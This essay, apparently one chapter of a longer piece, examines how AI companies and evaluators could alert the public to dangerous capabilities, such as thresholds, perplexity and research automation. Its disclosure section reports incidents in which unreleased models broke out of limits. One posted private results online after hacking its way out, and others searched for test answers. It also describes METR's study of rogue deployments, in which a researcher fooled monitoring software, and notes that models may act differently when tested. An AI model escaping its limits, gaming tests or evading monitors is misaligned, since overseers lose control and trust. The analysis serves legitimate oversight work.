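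Even if companies are honest about their thresholds, the thresholds may be too far apart. A model could improve a great deal between OpenAI's High and Critical levels without setting off a notice. Greenblatt considered requiring companies to disclose a crossing within some period, but concluded that their thresholds were too coarse for this to be enough, and that better ones were hard to work out in advance. The difficulty is partly that companies wrote their thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and the public may want to hear earlier than that. The experts in the survey favoured different thresholds for different purposes, so a company could set a lower one just for notices, if it could define one.

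### Scores on an agreed benchmark

If a benchmark score sets off the notice, nobody has to interpret a phrase like "severe harm". For example, companies could agree to notify the public when a model solves 60 out of 100 hacking tasks. An outside body could write the tasks, keep them secret and run the test itself, which would stop a company from training its model on the answers.

The rule would still have to set the test conditions and specify which run counts. On a test of 100 tasks, chance alone moves the score by about five points either way, so a model that solves 60% of such tasks on average will score below 60 almost half the time. A company that wanted to avoid a notice could run the test several times and report a low score. It could also give the model poor instructions, few tools or only one attempt at each task. Schuett and colleagues' respondents recognised the general problem,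 known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people have a reason to aim at it.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, noted in November 2026 that by the time of GPT-4, models had largely saturated the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era, so scores could hardly rise further. A fixed score would set off only one notice per company unless someone kept replacing the test. Pachocki also expected models to get better at recognising when they are being trained or evaluated. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score may be a poor guide to its behaviour in actual use.

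### The gap between internal and public models

Greenblatt suggested a special rule for models that are clearly more capable than anything the company has released. Once the company had used such a model internally for longer than a set period, it would have to describe the model in its next regular report. It would also test the internal model and a released one in the same way and compare the results.

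His example of a large gap was an internal model more than a year ahead at the 2025 rate of progress. Specifying the 2025 rate matters because if progress became twice as fast, a model six months ahead would have a lead that took a year to build in 2025, and a rule that counted only months would miss it.

Two models could both be harmless despite a large gap between them, so Greenblatt allowed for a minimum level of capability below which the rule would not apply, provided people trusted the company's assessment of that level. He admitted that "way more capable" was tricky to define and that companies could probably stretch the definition without doing anything brazen. They could also stretch "released", for instance by giving a model to a handful of customers and counting it as public. A company with no public models would have nothing to compare its internal one with, unless the rule used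 the best public model from any developer.

This trigger makes most sense if the main worry is secrecy, as it was for Kokotajlo, because it measures how far the public's understanding of AI has fallen behind. It works less well as a warning about attacks, because a model could become dangerous while only slightly better than the public one.

### Reports on fixed dates

Greenblatt preferred quarterly reports, although he also thought a deadline of about a month after each release would be much better than one before it. With a fixed date, nobody has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and no launch has to wait for a report. He would let companies delay disclosure by up to a few months, to give them time to work out what to say and make them less likely to reveal an upcoming product.

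Fixed reporting dates fit well with the regulatory approach the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended, which bases duties on a company's characteristics, such as its yearly spending on AI research, rather than on those of a particular model. A company above the spending threshold would owe its report even if it thought none of its models was dangerous.

Quarterly reports would make the public wait longer. If a capability is equally likely to appear on any day of the quarter, the next report will come six weeks later on average, and three months later at most. A permitted delay of two months raises the average to three and a half months and the maximum to five. Kokotajlo guessed that the disclosure lag was already about three to nine months, so on these assumptions quarterly reports would shorten the longest lags and make little difference to the shortest. A company could also delay disclosure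 by another quarter by scheduling a test with a potentially awkward result for the day after the reporting period closed.

Greenblatt accepted that a report might come after the risk had begun. He argued that results from one model are decent evidence about the next, as long as progress is gradual and safeguards have some margin. Ideally, the safeguards would be good enough for any model the company had a reasonable chance of training within six months. Much faster progress would use up the margin, and he thought companies would then have to report more often.

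### Warnings before and during training

A company can disclose useful information before a model exists. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) proposed that companies disclose a planned model's training dates, computing power, data and expected capability level, and whether that level will approach a risk threshold. Companies could tell the public or only trusted bodies such as governments. Outsiders could then check whether the parts of the plan are consistent, and question a company that planned an enormous training run but predicted a modest model.

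Belfield thought early warning would help governments prepare, for example by strengthening cyber defences, and make them less likely to overreact when the model appeared. Companies could give it with little effort because they already have the information. They might object that it would help rivals guess their costs and release dates, and he wanted to weigh that harm against the public benefit in each case. But training often produces surprises, so a notice given this early is only a forecast.

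Computing power is the simplest thing to measure during training, but the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed disagreed about its value. Some liked that outsiders could verify it, while others warned that companies could game a limit on it and that such a limit could quickly become ineffective. They widely agreed that it should not be the only test of whether a system's risks are unacceptable.

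### Perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a different measure, perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model in its first stage of training, called pretraining, reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It has predicted well if it gave a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Over a passage of N tokens:

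log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability given to each actual token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. Developers measure perplexity on text the model did not see in training. The introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) explains that a model tested on its own training data can get close to a perfect score by memorising it.

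Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on November 22, 2026, gives internal values going back to GPT-3.5. He measured them on the company's own codebase, so they show how well the models predict code. The figures in the third column are correct only if OpenAI used natural logarithms, which is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
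|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model used on open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.7 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

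Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. He does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.7 either, and says OpenAI may not be testing for it today. Perplexity is attractive as a trigger because a company can calculate it at any point in pretraining without knowing what to look for, whereas a framework threshold works only if someone has thought of the danger in advance. But from perplexity alone, a company could tell the public only that it had trained a model likely to have surprising abilities. Perplexity therefore seems more useful for deciding when a company must run further tests than when it must notify the public.

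Pachocki instead wanted companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. His proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). He also set no first limit or date, as the business news site PYMNTS noted.

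He acknowledged four problems with the measure. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It misses progress made after pretraining. No one knows the lowest value a model could reach, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, he expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in intelligence, so evenly spaced triggers would become less adequate.

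Comparison is harder still because companies divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 120 (the sum in the formula, before dividing by N). If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 0.92. If the other splits it into 170, its model's log-perplexity is 0.71, and the model appears to be generations ahead. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens would remove this difference. Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's tokens and, with permission, OpenAI's test data, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model.

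Perplexity does not account for later training, which is probably a more serious problem for a notice. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scores close to GPT-4, though it came out almost three years later. In that time, companies taught models to reason at length before answering, which Pachocki says drastically increases their capabilities without reducing perplexity. A trigger based on perplexity alone would not have gone off for most of that period. Anthropic's chief science officer raised the same issue in December when he published his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called the measure an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He noted that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

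In January, before Pachocki made his proposal, Google DeepMind researchers had found a more technical weakness. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) showed that perplexity mixes up accuracy and confidence. On a task with two possible answers, a model that is right 80% of the time but always 99% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.93. A model that is right only 70% of the time, and always 70% confident, gets a better score of 0.61, since lower is better. The researchers also proved that if a model of a common type can copy one long string correctly and with near certainty, there must be another string that it copies wrongly while its log-perplexity is close to zero. This is a good reason not to choose between two similar models on perplexity alone. It matters less for a trend across several generations, where the gains in ability are obvious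 from other evidence.

A company could also manipulate the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, wrote that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it is a concrete number. They supported limits based on perplexity but preferred other ways to slow AI development.

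Despite its faults, the published curve gave the public new information by showing that log-perplexity fell much faster in 2026 than before. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI doing research, which may deserve its own trigger. If overall progress has sped up as much, the quarterly reports that Greenblatt proposed in 2025 may already be too infrequent.

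### How often a test would be wrong

Any trigger that relies on testing will produce some false notices and miss some real dangers. Suppose a company tests 20 safe versions of its models in a year, using a test that wrongly flags 5% of safe models. The chance that the test flags none of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the company has a 64% chance of issuing at least one false notice that year.

The company could wait for a second, independent test to confirm the first before issuing a notice. Both tests would wrongly flag a safe model only 0.25% of the time, which cuts the yearly chance of a false notice to about 5%. But if each test detects 90% of dangerous models, the two together detect only 81%. Alternatively, it could issue a notice if either test was positive.

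| Rule for giving notice | Chance of a false notice in a year | Chance of detecting a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 64% | 90% |
| Two positive tests out of two | 5% | 81% |
| At least one positive test out of two | 87% | 99% |

The rule also affects how much people can trust a notice. If one of the 20 versions is dangerous, a single test will on average produce about as many false notices as true ones. If the company requires two positive tests instead, about 94% of its notices will be true. For a public notice, this probably justifies the lower detection rate, since people may stop listening after several false alarms. The company could also catch a missed capability when it tested the next version, though the notice would come later.

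Real tests are less independent than this, because versions of the same model tend to pass or fail together. If the 20 versions came from four models, and all the versions of a model always gave the same result, a single test would produce a false notice in about 19% of years, not 64%. The second test may also share the faults of the first. If both use the same kind of hacking exercise, a model that passes one by luck or memorisation may pass the other, so the second result adds little. It would be better for a different team to run the second test using a different method. The rule would also need a deadline for that test, or a company could avoid giving notice by never running it.

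### Uncertain findings and missing tests

OpenAI sometimes treats a model as over a threshold because the company cannot rule this out, and its August warning about Astra was similarly tentative. This is like acting when either of the two tests in the example is positive. The company will miss very few dangerous models but will flag many safe ones.

Adding safeguards when a company cannot rule out a dangerous capability is often sensible, because an unnecessary safeguard costs money and causes some inconvenience, while a missing one could lead to a catastrophe. The case for issuing a public notice on the same basis is weaker, because each false notice makes the next less believable. As models improve, companies will also find it harder to show that a dangerous capability is absent, so "cannot rule out" could become the normal result for every new model, and citizens would learn little from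 it. A company may also have less reason to keep testing once the safeguards are in place, in which case nobody finds out whether the model has the capability. Companies that do publish such findings should say plainly that they have not confirmed the capability, and when they expect to know more.

If a company has to give notice only after a positive test, it has a reason to test late or not at all. A rule could remove that incentive by setting a date for each test and treating an overdue test as positive. The company would then have to tell the public that it could not rule the capability out. It could still run the test badly, with weak instructions or too little computing power, and only someone able to inspect its methods or repeat the test would be likely to notice.

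## Research automation as a threshold

Keeping a model in-house protects against misuse by customers, but it does little about research automation, because the company that trained the model has the most use for an AI researcher. It can use the model for research without releasing it, and may develop its next model sooner as a result.

Faster research also makes the disclosure lag more serious. Kokotajlo guessed a lag of three to nine months. METR recently estimated that research at Anthropic runs at 1.9 times its old speed, and at that rate the lag would cover about 6 to 17 months of progress at the old pace. The public would fall further behind even if companies were no more secretive than before.

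Research automation could also bring other dangers forward. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists it alongside cyberattacks and loss of control, and says it could amplify both. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, were less sure of the overall effect. Faster research could bring forward defences and medical benefits as well as weapons. AI could help people check research, but it could also produce far more than they can check. They call the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap", and think automation could widen or narrow it.

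Outsiders cannot settle these questions by testing released models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks measure what a model can do, but only evidence from inside the companies can show how much it speeds up AI development.

### How an intelligence explosion could stay secret

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, which improve the research again, until they surpass people in almost every field. The argument that a company could go through one in secret has six steps:

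1. A company builds models that can do most of the work of its engineers and researchers.
2. Its best models are now worth more to it as researchers than as products. It keeps selling older ones to pay its bills.
3. It has reasons to hide what is happening. Rivals might speed up, foreign spies might try harder to steal the weights, and its own government might shut it down or take it over.
4. Secrecy gets cheaper as AI takes over the work. Fewer people need to know, and the company can monitor everything its AI workers do and erase their memories, which it cannot do to employees.
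5. An employee who raises the alarm may not be believed, since the public has heard many exaggerated claims about AI. She would need documents or model outputs to prove hers.
6. If the whole process takes only a few months, it may be over before anyone outside can respond.

Some steps are weaker than others. The company would need enormous data centres, which anyone can see in satellite photographs, and perhaps tens of billions of dollars, which are easier to raise with an impressive product to show investors. But a data centre full of AI researchers looks much like one that serves customers, and the company could finish most of the construction beforehand. Foreign intelligence agencies might well find out, but they would be unlikely to tell the public.

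One objection is that progress may stay gradual. A more intelligent model is not always much more useful, and automated researchers would still need computing power for experiments. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. He wrote this before METR's study of Anthropic.

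Gradual progress inside a company can still look sudden from outside. Suppose a company releases a model every six months while its pace of research doubles between releases. The first release brings six months of progress at the original pace, the next brings twelve, and the one after that twenty-four. Employees would see each improvement as it happened, but customers would see larger and larger jumps. More frequent releases would make the jumps smaller, so the objection holds if companies keep releasing their best models promptly.

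Another objection is that competitors would be close behind. If cheap models can do much of what expensive ones do, a hidden lead is worth less, and a company that withholds its best model loses sales to one that doesn't. Competition would probably limit how far any single company got ahead, but the public still might not know how far the leading companies had advanced as a group. Three companies could each automate their research in secret at the same time. If only a few companies were in the lead, regulators would at least know where to look.

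In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how much of their research was done by AI, which is some evidence against the third step. But both companies still depended on customers and investors, and the argument concerns a later stage when they might depend on them less. Even if a secret intelligence explosion is unlikely, it may justify a notice, because a notice would take little effort and there might be little time to react without one.

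### Where the companies set their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers research automation under AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with their work in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and OpenAI can sustain that speed for several months.

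Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Chan and colleagues quoted it in March 2026, sets its threshold at the point when AI progress that would have taken two years at the 2018–2024 rate takes one year.

OpenAI can check whether a model has reached its High level by studying what the model does for the people who use it. Anthropic has to measure progress across the company, which takes months, so a notice based on its threshold would come after the acceleration had begun. A company could also work at 1.8 times its old pace for a year without crossing Anthropic's threshold, and the public would get no notice based on it during that time.

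METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it does not settle whether the stronger Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold.

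### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

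The definition is easy to understand but hard to check, because it doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. A system that completed a three-day task once in ten attempts could arguably qualify. OpenAI also did not explain whether an intern-level system meets its definition of High, which refers to a mid-career engineer.

OpenAI did publish a good deal of supporting evidence:

- By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. At the 90th percentile the figure was more than $7,000.
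- The research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people.
- Agents succeeded more often between January and July at tasks of several lengths, as judged by another AI system. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.
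- High-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the text that agents produced.

OpenAI acknowledged that some of this evidence proves little. Researchers ran more experiments than ever in August, but they also had much more computing power. Counts of code are hard to interpret, though easy to collect, and as AI takes over some tasks, the remaining ones limit progress more. OpenAI's success rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace.

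The company presented the post as a way to inform public debate, and argued that the law should require it and other developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that Pachocki published a warning at the same time about the dangers of faster progress. He called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The company did not say whether the achievement had crossed its own threshold.

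### Anthropic's automation index

Eleven days later Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index. The index used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where it works without any human in the loop. The levels that matter most here are AL3 and AL4. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

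Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did not reach AL5 in any area the company measured. AL5 would require Claude to identify a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic built the index behind these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings.

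Using Claude to rate Claude's work makes it practical to review so many records, but the model doing the rating could miss the same things as the model that did the work. An outsider can't tell whether this makes the index too high or too low. Slack messages may also be a poor record of who had the important idea.

Another difficulty is that a small improvement can move a task from AL3 to AL4. Suppose that in February Claude needed three corrections from an engineer to complete a certain kind of task, and by August it needed only one, at the end. A rater might move the whole category from "collaborates" to "leads", though the engineer has saved perhaps an hour. If many tasks were just below the line in February, a moderate improvement could produce most of the rise to 26%.

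The index was one of several measurements. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research, and 12% of the portion that AI itself used for research. According to Raj, Anthropic cautioned that safety research may need less computing power than training. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also reiterated its plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which would let them check the ratings.

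### How a steep rise can leave a threshold uncrossed

In September Anthropic also published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This finding and the more than 26-fold rise in Claude's share of the leading role can both be true, because the index measures who does the work, while the threshold measures how fast the company advances.

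Suppose Anthropic's percentages are shares of the time the work would take people, and that each task has to wait for the one before it. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the company would work 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, which is far from double.

Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. Suppose it makes the 26% ten times faster, makes the 64% on which it collaborates one and a half times faster, and has no effect on the remaining 10%:

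overall speed = 1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.64/1.5 + 0.26/10) ≈ 1.8

This is still below the threshold. But if Claude made the collaborative work twice as fast, the overall speed would be about 2.2, and Anthropic would cross its threshold with the index still at 26%. The speeds in this example are invented, and computing power also limits how fast real research can go. Even so, a citizen can't tell from the index alone which side of the threshold the company is on.

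METR has since estimated the pace directly. It worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to information on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and staff interviews. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's finding that, by October, Anthropic was making about two years of progress in one. Using the company's benchmark index, METR estimated the acceleration since October 2025 at 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its overall range, allowing for other uncertainties, was 1.3 to 3.

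METR attributed roughly 80% of the gain to the use of AI in research. That share of the increase from 1 to 1.9 means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7, which is consistent with the system card. The same calculation gives 2.6 at the top of METR's range, so the study does not rule out that the threshold was crossed. METR's data also extend to a later date than the system card, and the pace may have changed in between.

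The choice of baseline could matter as much as the measurement. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the threshold refers to 2018–2024. Todd mentions Epoch AI's view that a faster trend began in early 2024. If progress in METR's baseline period was already 1.5 times as fast as in the earlier years, 1.9 times that pace would be nearly three times the older rate, though AI would not have caused all of the increase. METR also raised the opposite possibility, that growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow and made the later pace look more impressive.

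The public can't examine much of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of the material METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions, saying it would help other developers. METR warned that readers would have to trust its judgment more than usual. It also thought the benchmark index might exaggerate real improvement, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

Other recent figures from Anthropic sound much more dramatic. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* says engineers submitted about five times as many code changes as six months earlier, but repeats the researchers' caution that more code is not necessarily better code. In informal Slack polls in October, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. By August, agents directed by employees were working six times as many hours as the employees,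 but Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A company could try to impress investors by announcing the twelvefold figure, or to avoid regulation by announcing that it had not crossed its threshold.

A citizen could reasonably conclude from this evidence that AI does a large part of the research work at Anthropic, that people still direct it, and that the company is probably advancing considerably faster than it was a year earlier. Falling short of doubling doesn't show that the acceleration is safe, because Anthropic chose doubling as the threshold. If the company had promised to notify the public only when it crossed that threshold, the public would have heard nothing while Claude's share rose from under 1% to 26%.

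### What else companies could report

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics because they thought no single one would be enough. They rated how sensitive each would be for a company to share, and recommended four for confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide averages. The last column below lists the audience they recommended for each metric or, where they recommended none, an audience inferred from their ratings.

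| Metric | Sensitivity | Likely audience |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | Low | Public |
| Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Low to moderate | Public |
| How often oversight catches a model told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Public for totals, auditors for details |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Low to moderate | Public, often in system cards |
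| Fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Low to moderate | Public, perhaps as an industry average |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Low | Public |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | High | Government |
| How researchers spend their time | Low to moderate | Public, in broad categories |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Moderate to high | Auditors or government |
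| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Moderate to high | Government |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Public for headcount, auditors for the rest |
| Division of computing power among activities | High | Government, with rough public estimates |
| Computing's share of research spending | Moderate | Government |
| What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Public for a summary, auditors for details |

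The metrics companies are most comfortable publishing tend to be the least informative about automation. Test scores measure what AI could do in a simplified setting, and METR's review shows that a staff survey can prove little. Records of who makes major decisions and where computing power goes would be better evidence, but they would also reveal a company's strategy. Anthropic's figure for safety computing suggests companies can publish at least a small part of this sensitive data.

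Many of the metrics would also register automation only after it had happened, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. They describe a case in which AI does nearly all of a company's research but people still choose its direction, which could slow progress. If AI then took over that choice, progress might speed up dramatically while the metrics barely moved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that the proposal contains no clear point at which automation becomes excessive. The proposal would therefore work better as a regular report than as the trigger for a notice.

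Charnock and colleagues suggested further details that a general reader could follow, such as whether models work without human steering for minutes, hours or days, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. But they would let companies share the details of a model's autonomy only with trusted third parties, so the public might see just a summary.

In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the framework as a way to give Washington a closer look, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers. The framework's main audience is therefore officials, who could demand evidence that a company would never publish,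 but citizens would depend on them to pass on what they learned. The compulsory public tracking that OpenAI has called for would inform citizens directly. A law could serve both audiences by sending the sensitive records to the government and requiring each company to publish the share of its research that AI leads, an estimate of the pace of that research, and the baseline it used.

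## Who gives the notice, and through what channel

The developer learns of a new capability first and can publish a statement about it. It can also report to a government body, an outside evaluator or its shareholders, and some of that information may then reach the public. An employee can disclose the capability without the developer's agreement.

### The company's own announcement

A company can announce a capability the day its staff discover it, in as much detail as it likes. Nobody outside the company has to check the announcement first, and if the company announces nothing, outsiders will probably not know the capability exists.

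In July 2026 OpenAI reported two incidents, a day apart, involving unreleased models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes both. In one, a model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In the other, the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models searched for the answers to a test of their hacking skills.

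These reports gave the public useful information about unreleased models, but both incidents had left traces outside OpenAI. Hugging Face could have reported the break-in itself, and anyone could have found the results on GitHub. We can't infer much from these cases about what a company would do if a closed test, seen only by its own staff, showed that a model had become good at designing viruses.

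A coalition of campaign groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, complained about this dependence on the companies in a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models could do. That overstates the case, since OpenAI had already announced Astra's Critical classification and published figures on its automated research. Their other complaint, that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow, is harder to answer.

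The law does little to correct this. US consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a company takes some legal risk by publishing a false notice but much less by saying nothing.

*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes a kind of company publication that would be harder to slant. It objects that researchers writing a safety case have to argue that a model is safe. If they failed to make a good case, the company would very likely carry on anyway, so they would be under pressure to make a weak one look strong. The post recommends that companies instead publish the evidence for and against catastrophic risk, including incidents, interviews with employees, broken commitments and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out.

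One counterargument is that requiring companies only to report evidence of danger is too lenient. A company may find none because it didn't look very hard, and people will conclude that it can go ahead, whereas they would conclude that it should stop if it had to prove its model safe and couldn't. The post agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but doubts that a badly argued safety case would provoke anyone to act. It suggests including a safety case in the risk report for outsiders to criticise.

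It also says developers should acknowledge when they can no longer argue convincingly that their models are very safe. That acknowledgment would make a good public notice because readers need no technical knowledge to understand it, and it covers dangers for which the company has no threshold. But a company would find it extremely awkward to publish, so someone else probably needs to push the company to do so.

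The post therefore proposes that outsiders with no financial ties to the company review the report, ask for more information and comment publicly on what the company has removed. Ideally they would write the report themselves, working inside the company with an employee's access. The author admits that staff might then put less in writing, for fear that it would appear in the report. The full version would be expensive, so it might begin only once AI had sped up progress in algorithms by about 1.5 times. A commenter warned that companies could delay for a long time by disputing how to measure the speedup. METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic suggests that Anthropic has probably passed that point already.

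### A government institute that withholds the name

In 2024, Ball and Kokotajlo proposed instead that a government institute make the announcement without identifying the developer. The company would report its finding in confidence, and the institute's scientists could repeat the test before publishing. Readers would have more reason to believe the institute than the company, because the institute has no product to sell.

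It is hard to keep a company anonymous when there are so few candidates. Suppose the notice could refer to any of five companies, and well-informed observers give them these odds:

| Company | Odds at first | Odds once observers know that only A and B had finished a large training run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 57% |
| B | 30% | 43% |
| C | 15% | 0 |
| D | 10% | 0 |
| E | 5% | 0 |

A's new figure is its old one divided by the total for the companies not yet ruled out, 40 ÷ (40 + 30). Observers might learn about the training runs from job advertisements, power use or gossip, none of which the institute controls. Rivals can also reveal whose model the notice is about. If B truthfully denies that it is B's, observers can conclude that it is A's.

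Observers may also settle on the wrong company. If everyone blames A because it has a 57% chance of being the developer, they will be wrong 43% of the time, and A may lose customers over a model it never built. A then has a strong reason to issue a denial, which exposes B.

The institute could protect the company better by leaving out the date or combining several months of findings into one announcement. But then a hospital's security team might learn only that some developer had reached some dangerous capability in the past six months. If the institute states that a model can break into well-defended networks, the team can prepare without knowing who built it. Citizens lose more from anonymity, because they can't ask an unnamed company what safeguards it has or whether it plans to continue.

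Government scientists also work for politicians. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed AI executives' calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". An institute director who answers to that president might hesitate to announce that a model had moved closer to having that ability. A legal duty to publish within a fixed number of days would leave less room to delay.

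The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would give the government more powers. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials with those powers would be well placed to warn the public, but auditing a company or suspending its work doesn't in itself tell people what its model can do.

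### An outside evaluator

METR has told the public more than any other independent group about several companies' internal models at once. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published on May 19, 2026, covered February and March. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information such as how the companies used them. It tested the models on four of its own benchmarks, two others, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. The companies also told METR privately about cases in which their agents had misbehaved.

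METR mainly examined whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

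Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, acting as a misbehaving AI. He disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors can read a model's written reasoning, and METR judged that they would have caught him almost immediately with access to his notes. It concluded that doing the same would be very hard for current models.

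A newspaper reader can understand these conclusions, and METR did not have to wait for a model's release to publish them. METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of single models at launch, at least for judging the risk of misalignment, which agrees with Greenblatt's case for regular reports. However, METR's summary gives the findings for the four companies as a group, so customers and voters can't tell whether one company's agents were more dangerous than another's. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says METR also prepared a private report on each company. Companies may be more willing to take part on these terms.

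The process was also slow. METR published about seven weeks after the period it covered ended, so the public would have waited 15 weeks to hear about a capability that appeared on February 1. That is reasonable for a careful study of four companies, but too long for an urgent warning.

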